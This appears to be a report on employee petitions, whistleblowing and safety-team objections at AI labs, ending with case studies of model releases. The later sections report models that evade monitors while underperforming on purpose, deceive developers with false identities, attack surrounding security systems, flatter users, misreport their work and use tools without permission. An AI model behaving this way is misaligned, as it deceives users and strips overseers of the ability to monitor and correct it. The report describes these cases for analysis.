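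Those talks did not satisfy the unions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), they applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot. If they win, they would represent roughly 1,000 to 1,200 people. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout and has listened to staff on both sides.

The organisers want Google to end its contracts with the two militaries, restore the weapons pledge and let individuals refuse some projects on ethical grounds. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's lawyers think the union could bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. British law largely supports that view, because when the committee imposes recognition, it covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more. Even a union that wins the ballot may therefore have no right to negotiate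 over deployment. It could still press for that right informally, and letting individuals refuse certain work looks more like an ordinary term of employment than cancelling a government contract does.

### The letter that brought Sam Altman back

The most effective employee petition at any AI lab supported the lab's chief executive. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The following Monday, employees demanded that the directors reinstate Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, appoint new independent directors, and resign.

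The signers wrote that they might otherwise resign and join Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had just hired both men. By the end of the day, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman was back by late Tuesday night, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Money was one of several reasons the signers had to act. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale to collapse or go ahead at a lower price. The sale was back on track once Altman returned, according to *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*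 (Heeter and Clark). Staff who thought the board was destroying the company also stood to lose a lot of money if they were right.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave two further explanations in an interview that Gizmodo (2024) summarised: staff had heard that the only choices were Altman's return or the end of OpenAI, and many feared retaliation if they opposed him. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified in 2026 that the board had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Both women were on the losing side of the dispute, and McCauley was repeating what others had told the board, so their accounts should be treated with some caution.

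But at least one director signed the letter because he believed OpenAI might collapse. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had helped remove Altman, and he testified that he then signed against his own board to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). The board had also told staff very little about its reasons for removing Altman, so an employee who didn't care about the share sale could reasonably have signed because the directors seemed to be acting recklessly.

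The number of signatures doesn't show which of these motives employees had or how many would have left. Employees later admitted that few of them wanted to work at Microsoft and that the letter was partly a bargaining chip, according to a Business Insider report summarised in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). The threat worked because the board could not safely assume it was a bluff, and OpenAI would have struggled to continue if even half the staff had left.

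The staff defeated the one body with authority over the chief executive, though the board had not dismissed him to stop a dangerous release. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023) reported that Emmett Shear, the board's choice as interim chief executive, said the dismissal did not come from any specific disagreement about safety. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety.

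*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review article, calls employees in this position "superstakeholders". OpenAI and Anthropic both limited the power of ordinary shareholders so that profit-seeking would not overwhelm their missions. But they also pay scarce staff partly in shares, which gives them a financial interest in growth and the power to defend it. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe the same events from the investors' side, noting that the board came close to wiping out their investment by dismissing Altman.

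This makes it risky to treat employee power as a safety measure in itself. By threatening to resign, staff could either support a board that delays a launch or punish it for the delay, depending on what they want at the time.

### Petitions addressed to governments

Some employees have appealed to governments instead of their employers. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees signed an open letter to California's attorney general opposing the company's plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The signers could no longer threaten to quit, but the attorney general had legal authority over the nonprofit and could obstruct the plan. The next month, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

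*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, had far more support and asked for less. It lists 1,171 employees of AI companies. Its signers asked the US government to back international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of improving AI. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, notes that the signers asked only that the option to pause or slow down exist, not that anyone use it yet.

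This petition differed from the Maven letter in that nobody threatened to resign and no company had to give anything up. An executive could sign it and approve a launch the next day without inconsistency. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the labs should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, which would have required more of the signers' own companies.

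The statement may still have been useful. A lab willing to slow down if its rivals do needs to know that they are willing too, and the signatures made this much easier to see. OpenAI paused some training the following month, but there is no good evidence that the statement caused the pause. OpenAI attributed the decision to the Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra.

### When petitions work

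Comparing the cases helps show what the successful ones had in common. The percentages are approximate shares of the parent company's total staff.

| Case | Demand | Signers | Pressure | Response | Did the result last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | End a Pentagon contract | About 4,000 (5%) | Publicity and resignations | Google did not renew, and pledged not to build weapons | Pledge removed in 2025 |
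| Dragonfly, 2018 | Openness and a role in ethical review | About 1,400 (under 2%) | Publicity, helped by politicians | Google ended the project but gave staff no formal role | The project stayed closed |
| Army headset, 2019 | Cancel a contract | About 250 (0.2%) | Publicity | Microsoft refused | No concession |
| Nimbus, 2021–24 | Cancel a contract | About 390 at two companies (far below 1%) | Publicity and sit-ins | Both companies kept the contract; Google dismissed protesters | No concession |
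| OpenAI, 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | 747 (97%) | Threat of mass resignation | Altman returned | Yes |
| Google, 2026 | Refuse classified military work | About 1,000 (0.5%) | Publicity and a few resignations | Google signed the contract | No concession |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | US support for ways to slow AI | 1,171 across several companies | None | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Too early to say |

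Haydn Belfield studied six years of such campaigns in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He attributed their successes to a strong shared culture and to bargaining power, because skilled people were scarce and in high demand. Both had weakened at Google by 2026, if Laura Nolan is right about the closed mailing lists and the effect of layoffs.

Raising a visible question of values helps organisers collect signatures, but it does not make a company give in. Maven fits well with the common explanation that petitions succeed when they raise such a question, the staff are hard to replace and the project is small. But the headset, Nimbus and the classified contract also raised visible questions of values, and staff lost each time.

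Scarce skills are not enough to make a petition succeed either. DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and Steinhorn reports that the company worries a good deal about losing them, but only a few left over the Pentagon deal. Google also had more to lose by refusing than it did in 2018. Reuters put the value of such contracts at up to $200 million each, and rivals had already accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused them, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products.

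The size of the project matters mainly because it affects how much a company loses by giving in. Employees at OpenAI made about as large a demand as they could, replacing the board, but losing almost all of them would have been a bigger loss. A better explanation is that companies yield when they expect to lose more by ignoring the signers than by agreeing with them. This fits all the cases reasonably well, partly because it is flexible. There are also few cases, and all of them reached the press. If managers quietly dropped a project after 50 people complained, the table would not include it.

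No publicly known staff petition has stopped a lab from releasing a model because of a dangerous capability. Some attempts may have stayed secret, but a plausible reason is that a petition works only if many people understand the objection. At OpenAI in 2026, the evidence about the agents was scattered among a few teams. The two employees who reportedly warned executives about monitoring could not have gathered hundreds of informed signatures without first telling hundreds of colleagues about a security weakness.

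Like the student groups that Stasser and Titus studied, petitions bring out what everyone knows much more easily than what one person knows. Wider access to test results would help somewhat. Anthropic gives its full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, which is enough people to raise an informed collective objection, though the evidence has to be in the report.

### Whether a petition should count

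Managers have good reasons not to treat a petition as a vote. The signers choose themselves, and a thousand signatures at Google don't show what the well over 100,000 other people there think. Signers have no duty to read the evidence, hear the other side or answer for the results if the company does what they ask. At OpenAI, nearly everyone signed within a day, when almost nobody outside the board knew why it had acted.

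Petitions also leak, often intentionally, because publicity is one of the few ways staff can put pressure on a company. But a leaked argument about a model's weaknesses can help someone who wants to exploit them. Companies that fear leaks tend to tell their staff less. Google, for example, closed its mailing lists after Maven, which may have left it less able to hear about other problems.

Nadella's argument adds a democratic objection, that engineers at a technology company are a small and well-paid group, and it isn't obvious why their views on defence should prevail over those of an elected government. This is a strong reason to deny staff a veto over lawful contracts but a weaker reason to ignore them, since a company is free to decline work and the government had not consulted the public about this particular use.

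In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan identify three grounds on which workers claim a say: they may be subject to the system themselves, they have an interest in how their work is used, and they know the system closely. The last is the most relevant to safety. It gives employees a claim to be heard on what they have seen, but much less of a claim to decide whether a country should use AI in war.

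The objections that signers are self-selected and have a financial interest are also weaker than they first appear, because executives have shares and launch schedules too. And a petition can contain an argument worth answering whoever signed it, such as the Google employees' point about classified networks. Google could have told them whether it would be able to detect misuse there and, if not, why it thought the risk acceptable. According to the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan, the closest Google came to an answer was an internal memo on responsible AI and military partnerships that did not explicitly acknowledge the deal.

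A company could have a duty to give its staff a reasoned answer before signing a contract, even if they had no power to block it. Under that rule, Google would have had to tell its staff about the negotiations while they still had time to object.

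## What happens when one employee raises an alarm?

An employee who alone has seen a problem can seldom rely on a petition and needs to tell someone who will act. The main options are a manager, an internal hotline, a board committee, a government agency, an outside evaluator and a journalist.

### Where a concern can go

Most people start with their manager, who can usually understand a technical point and may be able to fix a small problem the same day. But the manager may also be responsible for the launch schedule, or have made the decision that worries the employee. A hotline, often a website or phone line run by an outside firm, lets employees report anonymously. But in a team of six, a detailed report about one test can make it nearly certain who wrote it.

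An employee could take the concern to a board committee, which may have the authority to stop a release, but its members work part-time and need someone to explain the evidence. A government agency can demand documents and seek fines, but it can seldom do so in the few days before a launch. An evaluator such as METR would understand the evidence quickly, but the employee may not have permission to share it. Telling the press would inform the public, including people who might exploit any weakness the employee describes.

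Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, went public in September 2026. He resigned over concerns that Anthropic and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic then publicly confirmed some of what he had said, according to Fortune (2026). One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic deserves credit that its staff felt able to write this under their own names. But they were describing a general danger, and an employee who announces that next month's model has a particular flaw takes a different kind of risk.

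### What the labs promise

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy covers AI safety as well as ordinary misconduct, and it forbids retaliation. Employees may also report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and California's attorney general. Since April 2024, OpenAI has offered a 24-hour anonymous hotline.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates OpenAI's current policy as the most comprehensive at any frontier lab. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of the previous version, so it was partly judging the response to its own advice. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized the older policy for routing reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. A better-written policy can do little about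 another complaint, that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff without giving a reason and that they may lose valuable future payouts if it does.

Anthropic's staff can raise concerns through three channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous line for suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI points out that the published rules for the anonymous line cover only those breaches and leave other misconduct to policies Anthropic has not released. A tester who thinks a release complies with the policy but is still dangerous would therefore have to use the forum or go to a manager. Anonymous reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps make the release decisions that some of the reports will be about.

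Other labs disclose less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that, when surveyed in late 2025, xAI said it had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese lab Z.ai declined to answer. Google, Microsoft and Meta publish general codes of conduct that ban retaliation, but they wrote them mainly for problems such as fraud and harassment. AIWI says many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy. That is plausible, although AIWI is also campaigning for the labs to publish these policies.

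### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

OpenAI published its policy after a scandal. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that the company had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or mention the promise itself. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to the shares. OpenAI then released most former staff from the promise and said it had never taken anyone's shares back.

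The next month 13 current and former employees of AI labs, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the labs to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and to support open criticism. They also asked the labs not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had a hotline and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

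PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that in July whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They said the agreements could penalise staff for taking concerns to federal regulators and made them give up their right to a whistleblower's reward. OpenAI denied ever trying to block such reports and published its policy a few months later.

In April 2024 Woo and Palazzolo reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He also said the company had earlier given him a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

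### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get several labs to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which largely means that people can still follow a model's written reasoning. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. She had coined the term "pacing", which *Pacing the Frontier* later adopted.

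OpenAI at first said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cites reports that some of it may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called the matter a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026). OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing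 of safety team members*, 2026).

Korbak said OpenAI told him, aloud and never in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter published on 8 October, that the company was still writing its rules for such an investigation while the work was going on, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow the rules as they stood.

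Balesni wanted other companies to make commitments, so he had to talk to people there. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni wrote separately that he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. Messages to the executive appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She said she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

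All three denied being the source for an article in *The Information* about designs that would make models harder to monitor. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but said they had no chance to respond because OpenAI never raised it with them.

They addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. They urged OpenAI to honour Altman's September promise of ongoing, employee-like access for independent evaluators, and not to go ahead with developments that would make its models harder to monitor. They also wanted a public commitment to open discussion of safety, clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, and wide circulation of the letter inside the company, but they did not ask for their jobs back.

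OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, needed to commit to keeping models monitorable. It praised the three researchers for their contributions and their willingness to challenge ideas. ABC News noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company disputed their version of events but gave no details of the violations.

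The main dispute is whether the researchers broke rules that were clear at the time. OpenAI's explanation is possible, because the three describe quite different conduct and do not identify in their letter a particular safety warning that the company punished them for. A lab also has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including safety staff, who often know exactly where its models are weakest. But two of the three had jobs that required them to talk to outsiders about sensitive matters, and OpenAI has not published the rules it says they broke.

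Employers have good reasons to keep personnel files private, but colleagues who don't know what the offence was may avoid anything that resembles it, such as a frank call with an evaluator. The Safety and Security Committee could ask an independent investigator to examine the evidence and report whether the researchers' safety work contributed to their dismissal. No board committee, court or regulator had published a finding on the dismissals by early December 2026.

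### Ryan Beiermeister

OpenAI faced similar suspicions earlier in the year over Ryan Beiermeister, an executive in charge of product policy. She had opposed a plan to allow adult content in ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. The company fired her in early January, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported it in February, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the stated reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister denies the allegation, and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

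When a safety employee loses their job soon after raising an objection, the timing alone proves very little. Objecting is part of a safety employee's work, so almost any who are let go will have objected to something recently. This also makes it easy for a company to remove a critic and give another reason. Outsiders can't use the dates to tell retaliation from an unrelated dismissal, so it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof.

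### What the law protects

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, if employees show that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and tell officers and directors about the reports at least every quarter.

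SB 53's special protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. To be protected under SB 53, the employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law's requirements, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The employee must also report the concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to look into it.

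Outside evaluators and journalists are not on that list. Korbak and Balesni probably did the kind of work the law covers, but their conversations with people outside OpenAI would not by themselves count as protected reports.

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive also protects some people who go to the press, chiefly those whose earlier reports led to no proper action and those who reasonably fear an imminent danger to the public. An employer that dismisses a whistleblower has to justify the dismissal, as in California. But these protections generally cover only reports of a breach of the law, and a lab can make a reckless release without breaking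 the law.

The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report serious AI security flaws and dangers, as well as breaches of federal law, and employees could not sign these rights away. The bill was still in a Senate committee at the end of 2025.

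### Who exposes wrongdoing, and what it costs them

Studies of corporate fraud suggest that employees are an important source of warnings and that many face retaliation for giving them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. By their count, employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said their employers had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

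Money made a difference. In health care, where the government is a major customer and whistleblowers can receive a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from those industries in other ways too, and nobody can count the frauds that stayed hidden. Still, staff at AI labs face nearly the opposite incentive, because much of their pay is in shares that could lose value if they speak up.

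### Why more reports can be a good sign

A rise in hotline reports may be a good sign for a company, even if it alarms managers. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) compared over 900 listed US companies, using more than a million reports from NAVEX, which runs hotlines for other firms and also supplies Anthropic's. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. An increase of one standard deviation in use of the system, a fairly large difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

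The number of reports depends on how many problems a company has and how often staff report them. If a company has 100 problems and staff report 10% of them, its managers receive 10 reports. If another has 40 problems and staff report 50%, its managers receive 20. The second company has fewer problems, and its managers can fix 20 of them before anyone sues. Reporting depends on trust, so a hotline that receives few reports may be one that staff have given up on. Many of the silent employees interviewed by Milliken and colleagues had lost faith in their bosses.

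The correlation can't show that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Well-run companies may attract more reports and fewer lawsuits because they treat people decently. Every company in the study already had a hotline, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of installing one. Most reports concern everyday matters such as harassment, theft or conflicts of interest, so a lab could receive hundreds each year and never hear from the one engineer who knows that a model has escaped its test environment.

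A lab's board would learn more from the details of the reports than from their total number: how many concern model safety, how long managers take to answer, and what happens to the people who file them. If the board rewarded managers just for a high number, it would soon get many trivial reports.

### Aviation's confidential reports

Pilots can report safety problems through a channel outside both their employer and the regulator. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early because of a misunderstanding and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. The crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

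The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over running the scheme in 1976. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have submitted more than two million reports.

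No one knows how many crashes the aviation reporting system has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. But its history suggests that people report more when the recipient can't punish them, and that a warning kept inside one company may not help others. AI labs have a similar problem, since a model's escape from one lab's test environment may show rival labs what to expect from their own models.

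A reporting system like NASA's for aviation would be harder to set up for AI. Because there are only a handful of leading labs, removing a name may not hide who wrote a report, and some reports would describe weaknesses that attackers could use. An AI version would need tight security and a clear rule that using it does not breach an employee's duty of confidentiality. If it worked like NASA's, it would also be slow to affect any particular release, because NASA's analysts can alert the FAA and the airlines to a hazard but can't ground an aircraft.

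## Has a safety team's objection stopped a release?

A safety team's objection has probably stopped a release once in public view, in September 2026, when OpenAI dropped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. In the best-known earlier cases, companies overruled their reviewers, went around them or gave them too little time. If any group inside a lab can stop a dangerous release, it should be the safety team, which sees the test results before almost anyone else and understands them better than most petitioners or part-time directors could.

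### Bard

Google launched Bard, its first public chatbot, in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. *The New York Times* reported that two members of Google's Responsible Innovation group, which reviewed AI products for possible harms, thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements and had recommended blocking its release. According to the newspaper's sources, the group's director, Jen Gennai, then removed the recommendation from their assessment and played down the risks.

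Gennai disputed this. She said reviewers were not supposed to give a view on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She also said she had corrected wrong assumptions and added risks they had missed. A group of senior leaders then approved a limited launch, with a waiting list and warnings that Bard could make mistakes.

The leaders may have been right, since the launch led to no known disaster. But even if Gennai's changes improved the analysis, the people who approved the launch apparently read a version without the reviewers' conclusion. The reviewers could only advise, and their own director could edit their advice. If the original text had been attached to the decision, the leaders could have read it in a few minutes.

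### GPT-4 and the joint safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a stronger formal check, a joint Deployment Safety Board set up to review new models for serious risks before either company released them. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, described the test to *The New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4 and later confirmed that it had.

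In this case, Microsoft already had the model and went ahead without asking the joint board, so nobody overruled it. Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist*, a 2025 history of OpenAI, that OpenAI's own directors learned of the test only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Hagey also reports that Sam Altman had told the directors that the joint board had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one.

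The Indian test came up again in 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI safety employee, testified that the model had not posed a great risk. She worried about the precedent, because the company would need people to follow its safety process reliably once the models became more dangerous.

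People at OpenAI disagreed about whether the joint board had to review GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 released in November 2023. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had decided it didn't need the board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, who did not know where Altman had got that idea. In a recorded deposition that the jury saw in 2026, Murati testified that what Altman had told her was untrue.

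Altman may have misunderstood the lawyers. Either way, Murati caught the discrepancy only because she asked a second person. A veto can block only releases that someone submits for approval. If the chief executive can decide which releases to submit, the holder of the veto may never get to use it.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, a model that could talk with users aloud. The safety staff had about a week to run a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, and that some testers had felt pressured to hurry. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the team had finished the tests but the schedule had been tight, and that the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI said it had not cut corners.

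*The Wall Street Journal* later reported that staff had worked 20-hour days, and that a further analysis after the launch had found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. OpenAI stood by the release. In its assessment published that August, the company rated the persuasion risk as medium, one level below the rating that would have blocked the launch.

There is no public record of OpenAI overruling a formal objection. But a safety team needs time to gather evidence before it can object, and OpenAI's leaders weakened any possible objection by setting the release date first.

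A clearer override, which OpenAI itself described, came in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts and anger. Before the launch, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the automated tests and a trial with a sample of users had gone well. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

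OpenAI admitted that this had been the wrong decision, and said that in future such concerns could block a launch even when the measurements looked good. Like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers had noticed a real problem but couldn't quantify it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, with no known dispute over the decision. The model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, including the major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic had also spent 24 hours reviewing an early version's behaviour before staff could use it widely.

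Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to restrict the release. The company's leaders chose to, and nobody has reported that its safety staff had to push them. The restriction lasted about two months in its original form. In June, Anthropic released a safer version, a release that Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, called "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

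This is good evidence that a lab will sometimes give up sales to reduce a danger. It is much weaker evidence about a safety team's power, because nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the team asked for the restriction or what would have happened if the leaders had refused.

### Astra

OpenAI had a rule on "Critical" capabilities. In early August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking abilities had reached that level, so it slowed work on the model and expanded its testing. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

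When OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, it said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over "several weeks". On 28 August it had restarted the large training run it was holding back, though some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. Astra came out on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first and paying ChatGPT users within days. OpenAI had not announced a launch date before the slowdown, so outsiders can't calculate exactly how late the model was.

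During those weeks, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and added a monitoring system that can stop the model mid-task.

OpenAI also tightened its rules for internal use. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released at launch, new Astra models must now pass behavioural tests before staff can use them, and only some staff get access at first. This requirement holds models back automatically, so no employee has to be brave enough to ask for a hold. OpenAI also paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements until it did.

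One test, based on the Hugging Face breach, gave models very hard hacking exercises to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of trials when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how this test related to Astra's training, and added that having no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

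That caution soon looked justified. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published simulations in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, Astra invented false identities to deceive software developers (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but the researchers still found the behaviour concerning.

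OpenAI also released Astra without further delay despite a weakness that its own staff had found. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI argued that these results came mainly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often overall.

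OpenAI has not named anyone who objected to releasing Astra, or the person who decided on the slowdown.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The closest case to a safety team stopping a release is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to launch in October 2026. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. On 28 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had abandoned the launch over concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

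Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had become worse in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The first fault makes the second more serious, because a user who gets a false report may not find out that the model has overstepped.

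NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quoted a statement in which Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She did not refer to a particular threshold in the Preparedness Framework, which deals mainly with a model's capabilities. The objection to GPT-6.1 Astra was about how it tended to behave. OpenAI seems to have stopped the launch based on its researchers' and managers' judgment of the test results, though neither Zeff nor NPR names the person who made the decision.

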